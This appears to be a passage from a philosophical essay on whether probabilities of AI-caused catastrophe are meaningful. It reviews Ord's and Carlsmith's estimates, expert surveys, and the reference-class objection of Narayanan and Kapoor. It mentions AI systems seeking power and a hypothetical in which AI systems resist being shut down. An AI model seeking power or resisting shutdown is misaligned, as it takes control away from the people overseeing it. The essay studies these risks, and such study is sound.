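Most people who publish probabilities of AI catastrophe don't claim to have measured a chance. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI within the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. He defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. He presented the probability as his own best estimate and warned that it could easily be three times too high or too low. The estimate allowed for the efforts he expected people to make to reduce the danger.

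In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to make his reasoning easier to check by dividing the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the ones before: advanced AI becomes feasible (65%), people have strong incentives to build it (80%), safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (40%), some systems seek power in highly damaging ways (65%), this leads to humanity losing power permanently (40%), and the loss is a catastrophe (95%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, though by 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He described the inputs as rough subjective credences, whereas the factors in the similar calculation for the engineer's device came from a law about radioactive atoms.

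Surveys report the opinions of more people. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers. The median answer was about 5% for an outcome as bad as human extinction. The more recent survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which it carried out in May and June 2026, asked about a smaller catastrophe, in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It asked experts to suppose either that AI progress by 2030 is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant, or that it is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median answers were as follows:

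| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are conditional credences, so they don't give the experts' overall credence in a catastrophe. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, someone who accepted the figures for 2100 and had a credence of 0.3 in rapid progress would have a credence of (0.3 × 10%) + (0.7 × 2%) = 4.4% in a catastrophe. In an earlier wave of the same project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. The resulting figure of 23% can't be used as the experts' credence in rapid progress, because an expert who was certain that progress would not be rapid, but who expected 23% of the panel to disagree, would also have answered 23%.

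The wording of a question can matter even more. In a survey the Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". These people probably had no settled credence, and it is even less likely that they were reporting a chance.

Well-known individuals give equally varied figures. According to Axios, Elon Musk has put the probability of doom at around 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, whereas the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, gave a figure of 10% to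 20%, but told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

### The objection that there is no reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide public policy. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by appealing to past cases, a reliable theory or a record of successful judgement. They think all three fail for AI-caused extinction.

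Insurers can use past accidents to estimate a driver's risk, and the estimate might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers they include. Political events are harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that Greece's possible departure from the eurozone looked unique in 2015 but also belonged to wider classes, such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that every event is unique to some degree, but they think human extinction caused by AI is much less like any past event. They reject animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, because none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it. They also don't think there is a theory of AI comparable to the physics of asteroids.

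The remaining basis for a probability estimate is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The experts' median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

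Narayanan and Kapoor argue that good forecasting records don't settle who is right, because they reveal little about how well someone judges very rare events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling which forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

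These numbers are so large partly because the scores mix rare events with common ones. We could instead look only at the events to which the second forecaster gave 1%. Out of 2,000 such events, about ten would happen, rather than the 20 we would expect if 1% were right. A forecaster might have to make 200,000 predictions to produce 2,000 at 1%, but that is 500 times fewer than a hundred million. A more serious problem is that skill in judging other rare events may not carry over to AI extinction, and no number of forecasts about other things can fix that.

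Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is about justification, and its consequences depend on the account of chance. Hoefer would probably go further than they do and say that if no reference class has a stable record, there is no chance for forecasters to get right or wrong. He also holds that anyone who uses objective probabilities to explain or predict must explain what in the world makes them correct, and nobody has done this for a 10% chance of AI extinction. For Lewis, Albert and Loewer, a missing reference class makes the chance hard to discover but doesn't prevent it from existing. Narayanan and Kapoor don't have to choose between these views, because a government can't use a chance that nobody can estimate, whether or not it exists. They say they have no objection in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events.

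Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible. Another reader of the essay asks whether, given the uncertainty, policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. The reader has a point, because Narayanan and Kapoor also judge how likely an unprecedented event is under different policies when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. That judgement has no better reference class than the forecasts they criticise. They answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. This is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it concerns what a government may do, not how likely the catastrophe is.

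### If there is no chance, or an unknown one

If Hoefer is right that AI extinction has no objective chance, the Principal Principle doesn't apply to it, because there is no chance for anyone's credence to match. That doesn't imply that extinction can't happen or that the right credence is 0. Many ordinary questions are like this. A jury deciding whether a man forged a will may have good reasons to be 90% confident that he did, and nobody would think those reasons depend on a 0.9 chance that he forged it. Hubert suggests accepting more than one interpretation of probability, and a credence in AI extinction could fall under a different one from the probability of a coin toss.

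Such credences can still be unreasonable. They have to be consistent, so anyone who gives a 10% probability to AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 can't give 15% to its killing everybody by then. They should also respond to evidence. If researchers found that AI systems regularly resisted being shut down, everyone would have reason to worry more, and if researchers then found a reliable way to prevent this, everyone would have reason to worry less. But without a chance, there is no single correct value for everyone to aim at. Two people who had considered all the same evidence might reasonably settle on 2% and 10%, and no further fact about the world would make either of them wrong before the outcome was known.

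If AI extinction has a chance that nobody knows, a credence can serve as an estimate of it. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that the chance is 0.01, 0.3 that it is 0.1, and 0.2 that it is 0.4. By the averaging rule that follows from the Principal Principle, her credence in extinction should be 0.005 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.115. She can improve this estimate by learning more about the chance, and the width of her range shows how much there is to learn. She may also be unsure whether there is a chance at all. If she had a credence of 0.4 that no such chance exists, and would put extinction at 0.05 in that case, her overall credence would be (0.6 × 0.115) + (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.089.

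An estimate in this sense need not be close to the chance. Suppose she accepts Lewis's account and becomes convinced that the fundamental laws are deterministic. The chance of extinction from AI is then 0 or 1. If her evidence about AI is otherwise the same, her credence may well stay near 0.1. Her best estimate of the chance would then be about 0.1, even though she is certain that the chance is exactly 0 or 1.
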